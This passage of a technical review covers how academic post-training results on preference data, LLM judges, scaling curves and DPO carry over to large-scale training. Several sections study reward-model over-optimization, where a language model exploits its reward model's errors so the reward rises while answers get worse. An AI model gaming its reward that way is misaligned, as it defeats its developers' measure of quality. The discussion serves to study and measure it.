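| Dataset | Size | Who compared the answers |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, as Yuan and colleagues use it | about 61,000 pairs | GPT-4 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | about 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | Hired labelers |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | about 1.4 million pairs | Hired labelers |

Ranking four answers gives six pairs, so even InstructGPT's data amounted to at least 200,000 pairs. Meta's preference set for Llama 2 was 23 times the size of UltraFeedback. Meta collected it in weekly batches, using answers from recent versions of the model in training. Developers have since disclosed less. Meta's report on Llama 3, for example, describes the mix of its preference data but not the total. A loss function that helps when researchers have only 61,000 fixed labels may be unnecessary for a developer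 who can collect another batch, and experiments on UltraFeedback alone can't rule that out.

### Company terms on model outputs

Cui and colleagues could build UltraFeedback only because they could buy GPT-4's ratings. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google have similar clauses. The terms don't ban research, and university groups have published many datasets written or rated by commercial models. But the terms don't clearly define when an 8B research model counts as a competitor.

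The practical risk seems low for a group that only wants to publish a comparison of two losses. It rises when the group releases the trained model for others to build on, or works with a company whose lawyers want to know where every label came from. It is also unclear how far the terms apply to someone who downloads UltraFeedback but never agreed to them for those outputs. Other groups may therefore be free to use a method but not the model that demonstrates it.

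Labels from open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid much of this uncertainty, though these models' licenses can have conditions too. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 allows training other models on Llama's outputs but requires the resulting model's name to begin with "Llama". Changing the labeler also changes the data, so old results on GPT-4's labels may not hold for the new labels.

### Open-weight judges and JudgeArena

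The most direct way to deal with judge retirement is to use a judge that nobody can withdraw. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software, released in August 2026, that runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard with any judge the user chooses. The software records the judge, the prompt, the software versions and every verdict, so another group can repeat the evaluation years later. By default, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a probability that the first answer is better. For example, scores of 10 and 9 give 57%, and scores of 10 and 1 give 94%.

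Lushtaku and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with human votes on answers from 20 strong models, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The open model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.17, the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, and cost $0.25 per thousand verdicts, compared with $0.47 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 nano reached 0.11. The comparison included only small, cheap closed models, so it doesn't show that open judges match the best closed ones.

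A kappa of 0.17 is low, equivalent to agreement on about 58% of pairs if votes had only two equally common outcomes. When the researchers re-judged 200 of the comparisons themselves, they reached only about 0.2. People often disagree about which of two good answers is better, and no judge can reliably predict a vote when opinion is almost evenly split.

JudgeArena can also estimate a model's Elo rating, the scale that Chatbot Arena uses. Its estimates were off by 54 points on average. An error of that size can make one of two equal models appear to win 58% of the time, a larger advantage than the typical gain from a new loss function. The software makes clear which judge produced a score and lets others repeat the result, but it can't make small differences trustworthy.

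Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge other limits. JudgeArena scores aren't comparable with published leaderboards, or necessarily with scores from other versions of the software. Most of its prompts are public, so models may have trained on them. Researchers can also choose any judge, so they could try several and report the one that favors their method. A second judge from an unrelated model family, chosen before seeing any results, would be a partial safeguard. Li and colleagues found that combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced self-preference, though it raised agreement with human rankings only from 90.9% to 91.5%.

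### Checkable tasks, human votes and statistical correction

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge. Yuan and colleagues also ran GSM8K and several multiple-choice tests, which anyone with the models can still repeat. The results show that Hybrid-DPO did no obvious harm to knowledge or arithmetic, but these tests don't measure whether it gives better advice or clearer explanations, which is the purpose of preference training. Contamination and answer format can still distort the scores.

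Human votes measure the intended outcome directly, but they are slow to collect. In Feng and colleagues' study, graduate-level researchers needed 7.3 minutes per comparison in the easy version and 10.4 in the hard one. At the slower rate, 200 comparisons take about 35 hours. On difficult questions, the judges' preference also changed with the order of the answers in about a third of pairs. Collecting more votes reduces this kind of noise, but it doesn't remove biases that people share, such as a preference for length and confident style.

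A researcher can combine a few human votes with many cheap verdicts. Let $J$ be 1 if the judge prefers the new model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $H$ be the same for a human vote. With verdicts alone on $N$ prompts, and both kinds of judgment on another $n$, an estimate of the human win rate is

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(H_k - J_k\right)$$

The first term is the judge's win rate, and the second corrects it by the average difference between human votes and the judge's. If the $n$ prompts are a random sample, the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge. Each model in the comparison needs its own human votes, because the judge may overrate one method and underrate another. Adjusting every win rate by the same formula, based on a single accuracy figure such as the 70% Spangher and colleagues estimated for their judge, would not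 correct for these differences.

How many human votes does this save? If the two outcomes are about equally common and the judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of pairs, the correlation between verdicts and votes is $2a-1$. Even with unlimited free verdicts and the best possible weighting of the two terms, the number of human votes needed falls by at most

$$(2a-1)^2$$

The saving is 64% at 90% agreement, 16% at 70% agreement, and about 3% at a kappa of 0.17. At 70% agreement, the unweighted formula above would do worse than ignoring the judge.

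Measuring a win rate to within five percentage points takes about 384 human votes. A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time could reduce that to about 323. At Feng and colleagues' slower rate, those votes would still take 56 hours of work for each model compared.

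## Experiments across model sizes and training budgets

Better judges make comparisons between 8B models more accurate, but they can't show what would happen with a larger model or a longer training run. To predict that, researchers repeat an experiment at several model sizes or training budgets, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Pretraining researchers call such a curve a scaling law. As König and colleagues point out, the name implies external validity, so the curve has to predict runs outside the range used to fit it.

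### Over-optimization curves

The earliest curves of this kind in post-training describe over-optimization, in which a language model exploits errors in its reward model and the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured when overoptimization happens. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

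They optimized in two ways. One was PPO without a divergence penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where BoN stands for best-of-$n$ and each formula has its own constants $a$ and $b$. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$ and has a height of $a^2/(4b)$, so halving $b$ doubles both. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. With PPO, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy and only $b$ changed, so the researchers could predict how good the language model would get with a reward model of a given size.

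They also made one true advance prediction. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n=60{,}000$. The extrapolation is shorter than the values of $n$ suggest, because $d$ only rises from 2.4 to 3.2.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC, with seven values of $\beta$ for each. In place of the gold score, they used win rates judged by GPT-4. With a weak penalty, the 6.9B models did best after only a quarter of the first epoch and then declined. A paper that trains every method for one full epoch may therefore be comparing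 a method near its peak with one well past it.

IPO was less prone to over-optimization than the other two, and the 6.9B model showed little or none of it. The original IPO paper lacked this kind of evidence from real language models. The shape of the curve is less certain, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted the win rates about as well as the PPO formula, which had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence.

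The two studies found different effects of model size, but their results may not conflict. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2B and 6B, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. In the DPO-type experiments, the 1B model over-optimized almost immediately and the 6.9B model much less. However, a model trained with DPO also acts as its own reward model, so increasing its size improves both the policy and the reward model. Gao and colleagues held the reward model fixed in their comparison. They also found that larger reward models gave better gold scores, which could explain the difference. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites both comparisons in its review of how over-optimization varies with model size. One study tested two sizes and the other three, which is weak evidence for predictions about a frontier model.

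A later test asked how much preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B. For a simplified setting, they prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of the gold rewards, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain divergence, only more data can raise this limit, and it does so very slowly.

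Aouad and colleagues then raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two forms. Another 500-fold increase in data would improve the score as much as the first under $\log M$, but 23% less under $\sqrt{\log M}$. Results with the larger proxies favored the square-root form. All of these results come from selecting or reweighting stored answers, and they leave training a language model to future work.

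Large developers can also retrain the reward model on new human feedback as training proceeds. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last. The academic curves describe a fixed reward model, so they may overstate over-optimization for a developer who collects new labels every week.

### Reinforcement learning with 400,000 GPU-hours

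*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studied the training budget itself. The team, mainly from Meta with several university co-authors, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Even at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed in Li's comparison of algorithms, that would cost more than $1.2 million.

Most of their experiments trained an 8B model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, starting from a version of GRPO without the divergence penalty. Every 100 steps, the model answered 1,000 problems held out from the training set, 16 times each. They fitted the share of correct answers with a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

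$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the compute spent so far, and $R_0$ is the score before reinforcement learning. $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. A change to the method can raise the ceiling or only help the model approach it with less compute.

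The team first tested individual choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, or longer if training stayed stable, and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. It then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, it trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours and a much larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, for about half that. Three repeated ScaleRL runs gave ceilings within 1.5 points of each other, so the team treated differences of up to 2 points as noise.

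In the first stage, the loss function and numerical precision had large effects on the ceiling. Two newer losses, CISPO and GSPO, clearly beat DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, and computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing how the loss was averaged over tokens or how the advantages were rescaled mostly affected speed. Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about the scheme that lets the model keep writing answers while its weights are being updated. They mostly describe it as a gain in speed, but in an appendix they also credit it with a higher ceiling.

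The table gives the fitted values for some of the large runs.

| Run | Ceiling $A$ | $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B, batch size 768 | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 60.5% | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

When the team removed components from the finished recipe one at a time, every version reached about the same ceiling. Going back to DAPO's loss slowed training but hardly changed the final score. The precision fix, which had added nine points in the early experiments, made little difference to the 8B model, although it still helped Scout. A university group that added the fix to plain GRPO could correctly report a nine-point gain, but that gain would not carry over to a better recipe. The effect of a change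 depends on what else is in the recipe, even when model size and task stay the same.

Early training predicted later results well for stable recipes. A log-sigmoid curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run matched its results up to 100,000. For Scout, data up to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the score at 45,000. The choice of curve mattered greatly. When fitted to the same 50,000 hours, a power law, the usual form in pretraining, predicted that the 8B model would eventually solve every problem. The log-sigmoid curve put the ceiling at 64.5%, close to where the run leveled off.

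These are extrapolations by a factor of two or three, and they start from budgets that few universities have. The fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because early training follows a different pattern. Each run of the University of Washington's random-reward experiments took about 192 GPU-hours, so it would have ended long before the curve applies. Some problems also appear only later in training. The team that fitted the curves found that its baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its answers ran past the length limit, and that its version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000.

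The curves also predict scores on held-out problems like those in the training set. Results on AIME 2024 generally improved as those scores rose, but runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their held-out scores were still rising.

### How an early leader can lose

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for small budgets. Suppose two methods start from a model that solves 30% of problems, and both have $B=2$. The fast method has a ceiling of 55% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 65% and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

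| GPU-hours | Fast method (invented) | Slow method (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.0% | 37.0% |
| 4,000 | 53.5% | 47.5% |
| 6,000 | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| 100,000 | 55.0% | 64.9% |

A group that stops at 2,000 GPU-hours sees a 13-point lead for the fast method. More seeds and a better test would make the group more confident in that lead, which is real at that budget but disappears at about 6,000 GPU-hours.

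According to the fitted curves, the standard ScaleRL run had made about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer answers had made only 12% of its own. The longer-answer run eventually overtook the standard one. Academic papers on efficient reinforcement learning are especially vulnerable to this kind of reversal because they usually compare methods after a few hundred steps.

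Fitting curves to both runs can reveal the danger, but only if the runs are long enough. At 2,000 hours, the fast method in the example is already leveling off, a sign that its lead may not last. The slow method is still accelerating, and curves with many different ceilings would fit its data.

### A ceiling or a straight line

Some researchers use a simpler formula in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles:

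$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\mathrm{lin}}\log\left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)$$

This log-linear curve has slope $B_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and passes through the starting score at compute $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It has no ceiling, so it must eventually stop fitting the scores. The log-linear and S-curve formulas are hard to tell apart near the middle of the S-curve.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. The Berkeley group trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics plus some programming problems. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, continued training to step 350, and compared the predictions with the new scores. The extra 150 steps nearly doubled the compute.

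Both formulas fit the first 200 steps about equally well. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the log-sigmoid curve predicted. Predictions up to the doubled budget were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and the average score, but not for programming and planning, because those scores fluctuated more.

On AIME 2024, the two fits to the mixed run give very different predictions for training beyond step 200, where the model scored 46.2%. The log-sigmoid fit puts the ceiling at 46.6%, which leaves almost nothing to gain, while the log-linear fit adds 6.6 points for every doubling. The results from the extra steps supported the log-sigmoid fit in this case, but the first 200 steps could not have shown which fit would predict better.

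The estimated ceiling can also depend on how researchers measure compute. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, fitting the same scores gives a ceiling of 48.5% with compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute in training steps. Researchers who compare two methods by their fitted ceilings need to check that the result holds for both measures.

Doubling the budget also tests predictions only a short way beyond the fitted range. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, checked predictions at ten to a hundred times the compute used for fitting and concluded that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary tasks.

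Predictions based on the starting model's pretraining loss may be more dependable. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with a lower pretraining loss score higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99. The correlation was strongest at the largest reinforcement learning budgets. This helps a developer choose a base model, but is little help in deciding which post-training method to use on it.

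### How much tuning a small experiment needs

Small experiments may also mislead because researchers tune them too little. Lourie, Cho and colleagues at Meta and New York University studied this in pretraining (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried many random combinations of settings such as the learning rate and used the best one.

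No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations per size, and 16 were still too few to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Researchers have long disputed how to count parameters, but the choice of method made little difference by comparison.

Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A 99% chance of finding at least one good combination therefore takes about 56 tries at the smaller size and 14 at the larger. The extra tries are practical because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

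Even a well-tuned scaling law cannot be extrapolated indefinitely. The team compared two designs of the transformer, the network behind language models. One applies a stabilizing step called normalization before each layer's main computation, and the other applies it after. Normalizing first worked better within the tested range. For very large models, normalizing afterwards was predicted to do better if each design had its own lowest achievable loss, but not if both had the same one. The researchers could not tell from the data which assumption was right, and they preferred normalizing first partly because it was easier to tune.

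*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a 125-million-parameter model to predict which of 23 pretraining datasets would work best for a tuned one-billion-parameter model. A slight change in the small model's learning rate could reverse the order of two datasets. Each dataset had its own best rate, so using identical settings for all of them was not a fair comparison. With a very small learning rate, the rank correlation between the two model sizes rose above 0.95.

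Both studies are about pretraining, and their lessons may not fully carry over to post-training. An 8B model is 60 times larger than the 134-million-parameter models that were already fairly easy to tune, so university post-training may not be "small" in the sense that matters for tuning. Yet Qu and colleagues found a 12.6-point swing at 8B when they changed $\beta$ in DPO. This may be partly because $\beta$ changes the objective itself, unlike an ordinary setting such as the learning rate.

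The larger difference is that preference training has no measure comparable to pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues could rank runs by pretraining loss because models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues with DPO-type methods, neither the training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate among models of the same size.

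Researchers would have to compare hundreds of runs by a noisy win rate, and picking the highest scorer from so many runs tends to overstate how good it is. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a 20% win rate has a standard error of 1.4 points. If 256 equally good runs had independent errors of that size, the best would score about 4 points too high by luck. That is as large as many published gains, so the winning run needs a second test on new prompts.

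The cost depends on the method. Qu and colleagues' preference training takes under eight GPU-hours per run, so 256 runs would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. The same number of the University of Washington group's reinforcement learning runs would take about 49,000 GPU-hours and cost nearly $150,000.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds the best learning rate while training only some of a model's layers, then adjusts it by a simple rule for the full model. For a 6.7B model, this cut the GPU-hours needed to try 20 learning rates by about 90%. Part of the saving comes from storing intermediate results and reusing them in every trial. This reuse doesn't work when each trial's model generates its own training answers, as in GRPO, where the savings would matter most.

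Coarse conclusions seem to transfer from small models to larger ones better than precise conclusions do. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14B parameters, testing five ways to split a fixed number of labeled examples between SFT and a second stage of DPO or GRPO. The best split for a small model was not always the best for a larger one, but splits that were near-optimal for the small model usually remained near-optimal for the larger one.

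That is useful for planning, but the standard is loose. With a 10% tolerance, a method that scores 72% counts as nearly as good as one that scores 80%. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of splits passed, so a split chosen at random would often have passed. Differences between DPO variants are much smaller than this tolerance. Nobody has shown that these differences transfer between model sizes, and in Li's experiment, despite its flaws, method rankings reversed between 1.5B and 7B.

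### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

The length of training may explain why two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether models trained with verifiable rewards can solve problems that their base models cannot. Yue, Chen and colleagues found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that the trained models' reasoning was already present among the base models' possible answers. As training continued, the range of problems a model could solve when given many attempts often narrowed. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but training on a stronger model's solutions did add new ways of reasoning.

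Liu, Diao and colleagues reported the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). Khatri and colleagues describe the ProRL experiment as running for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours, with measures to keep training stable. The trained 1.5B model used solution strategies that its base model had not shown. If new strategies emerge only after long training, a study of short runs would miss them.

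But the two studies differ in more than length, and the Berkeley experiments show that the outcome can vary even at the same length. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of training. The table gives pass@1024, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After mathematics and code |
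|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| CodeContests | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 100.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

The score on a single attempt rose in every case. Coverage rose most on BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded. The AIME changes after mathematics training amount to two questions each. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so 1,024 guesses will find almost every right answer without any reasoning. Its first column therefore does not measure ability.

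The dispute also depends on what counts as new. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of success within 1,024 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1024} \approx 10\%$$

Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem to one in a hundred. The trained model will then almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts, so the problem looks newly solvable. But with 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly have solved it too. Since a language model gives every possible answer some probability, no finite sample can prove that an ability was absent. It is more useful to ask whether training makes a solution common enough to find in a reasonable number of attempts.

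Counting strategies has the same problem. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 answers from the base model. But an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Their own theory attributes both gains and losses in coverage to changes in how often a model uses each strategy it already has.

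The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than either side makes: short reinforcement learning runs often reduce coverage on mathematics tests where the base model already does well, and can increase it on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds. To isolate the effect of training length, researchers would have to follow one model through a long run on fixed tasks and measure pass@$k$ throughout. At *ProRL*'s budget and $3 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $48,000 for one seed.

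## Case histories of academic methods in large-scale training

Once a developer has tried a method in a large training run, nobody needs to extrapolate from small ones. Since 2023, developers have used several academic findings in large runs, and enough is public about a few of these cases to compare them with the original experiments. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because a developer usually changes many things at once and seldom publishes a comparison run without the new method.

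### DPO from 6 billion to 405 billion parameters

Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 evidence for DPO was modest. In their largest test, a six-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time.

Other teams then applied DPO to larger models. Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7B model trained with DPO, in October 2023, and Ai2 applied the method to a 70B model, Tülu 2, a month later. In July 2024 Meta used it for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta reported that it also tried online algorithms such as PPO, and that DPO needed less computing and performed better, especially at following instructions.

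Meta used a modified version of DPO. It left formatting tokens out of the loss because including them made models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. It also added a term to keep the probability of the preferred answer from falling, the problem Wills and colleagues describe. Meta kept a separate reward model, which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary, and used it to select the best of many generated answers. It also collected new preferences in each of its six training rounds.

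Part of DPO's appeal was organizational. A member of the Llama 3 team, quoted in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, said the simple loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO had worked best in tests and had let separate groups work on code or mathematics and feed their data into the same procedure. Lambert attributed most companies' choice of algorithm to simplicity, but expected online methods like PPO to have higher maximum performance. Nvidia used a variant of DPO for its Nemotron 340B model, while Apple used its own online reinforcement learning algorithm.

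Llama 3 shows that a modified DPO can be used in training a competitive 405B model. It is harder to judge whether PPO would have done worse with equal effort, because Meta published its conclusion without a detailed comparison.

DPO's role has since narrowed. Xiaomi's and Nvidia's 2026 recipes have no separate DPO stage, but Ai2 kept one in Olmo 3, its open model family of late 2025. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the DPO model more than it did the SFT model.

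### One recipe at three sizes

Ai2's Tülu 3 comes close to the test that König and colleagues ask for. Ai2 applied the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and published scores after each stage.

| Model | MATH after SFT | MATH after DPO | MATH, final | AlpacaEval 2 after SFT | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | AlpacaEval 2, final |
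|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.5% | 42.0% | 43.7% | 12.4% | 33.5% | 34.5% |
| 70B | 53.7% | 62.3% | 63.0% | 26.3% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| 405B | 63.4% | 59.9% | 67.3% | 30.4% | 49.8% | 51.4% |

A group with only the 8B model would have predicted DPO's effect on AlpacaEval 2 well. DPO raised the score by 21.1 points at 8B, 23.3 at 70B and 19.4 at 405B. The same group would have been wrong about MATH, where DPO raised the score by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B but lowered it by 3.5 at 405B. With 5,000 problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal.

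The final stage, reinforcement learning, added 1.7 points on MATH at 8B, 0.7 at 70B and 7.4 at 405B. Ai2 concluded that reinforcement learning helped mathematics more at the largest size. But nearly half of the 405B gain only reversed a drop caused by DPO. Together, DPO and reinforcement learning added 12.2 points to the SFT model's score at 8B, 9.3 at 70B and 3.9 at 405B.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The preference data differed between models because each model's data included its own answers. In the final stage, the 405B model was trained only on MATH problems, while the smaller ones were also trained on grade-school problems and on following instructions. The scores come from one released model per size, so the effect of the training seed is unknown.

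### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) also used Tülu 3 in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which tested whether a model can learn from answers that are no better than its own. They had two small Llama models, of 3B and 1B, answer the same prompts, and always marked the 3B model's answer as the better one without having a judge look at either. Then they trained Tülu 3's 8B SFT model on these pairs with DPO.

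The table gives the results on GSM8K, where the 3B model scores 75.7% and the 1B model 44.4%. The two results for imitation come from Geng and Lambert's July 2026 slides, *Research in the Wild*.

| Training of the 8B SFT model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3% |
| SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4% |
| DPO, preferring the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's | 81.5% |
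| DPO on Tülu 3's own preference data | 84.2% |

Pairs that treated a 3B Qwen model's response as better than a 1.5B Qwen model's did even better, raising the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2% to 63.4%. Tülu 3's own data, which required about $10,000 of GPT-4o labels, reached 63.0%.

In a control experiment, Geng and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on pairs of answers in which the preferred one had three bold headings and the rejected one had two. The model normally wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate the three-heading answers reduced the number to 4.4, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. When both answers had three headings, DPO barely changed the number. DPO had moved the model in the direction of the difference between the answers, far past either example.

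Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the parameters of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the correct ones, with 1 for a perfect match. Given suitable training settings and enough parameters, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

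where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. In a model with many parameters $N$ is usually close to zero, so a gap between two poor teachers is enough. But the left side shrinks as the student improves, from 75% of the teachers' gap at $\alpha_0=0.5$ to about 10% at $\alpha_0=0.95$. If language models behave at all similarly, delta learning should help a frontier model less than it helped an 8B one.

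### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning for Olmo 3's reasoning models within months. For 200,000 prompts, Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected one. The choice was partly practical, because the usual method needs a varied pool of models and few with openly readable reasoning were available. The Olmo team found that further SFT on Qwen 3 32B's answers made its model worse, whereas pairing those answers with much weaker ones improved it.

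| Test | 7B after SFT | 7B after DPO | 7B, final | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO | 32B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9% | 75.9% | 88.2% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 89.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% |

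On these four tests, DPO's effect had the same direction and a similar size at 7B and 32B. Ai2 later extended the 32B model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. The model's AIME 2025 score rose to 78.1%, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 69.1%, the same as before DPO. An academic paper that ended with the preference stage would have reported a 9.5-point gain in AlpacaEval 2 win rate that later training erased.

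Olmo 3 supports only part of the original claim. Its training did not test whether weak teachers suffice, because Qwen 3 32B is strong enough to beat the final Olmo 3 32B on LiveCodeBench by almost seven points. The test also wasn't independent, since some of Geng's co-authors worked at Ai2.

Getting the method to work in a full pipeline also took much more than the paper had described. Geng and Lambert list several problems:

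- **Data details.** Trained models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Finding a good mix of prompts was another puzzle that the original research had not dealt with.
- **Length bias.** The model did better on tests of hallucination but seemed to make things up more often in use. They traced this to a bias toward longer answers.
- **Order of stages.** One SFT model scored lower than another, but after DPO it was far ahead.
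- **Engineering.** The training loss misbehaved at larger scale, and the fix involved network settings and the way DeepSpeed divided the model among processors.

The reversed SFT ranking matters most for academic work because a team that picks the SFT model with the best score may be picking the worse starting point for DPO. Geng and Lambert's slides don't include scores for the reversal, but according to Interconnects, Apple had also found that its best instruction-tuned model didn't lead to the best model after RLHF. Apple therefore also checked how good the best of several sampled answers was before choosing a checkpoint.

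For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, Ai2 combined delta pairs with pairs chosen by a judge. It also included weak models in the pool the judge chose from, and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

### Side effects that outsiders found

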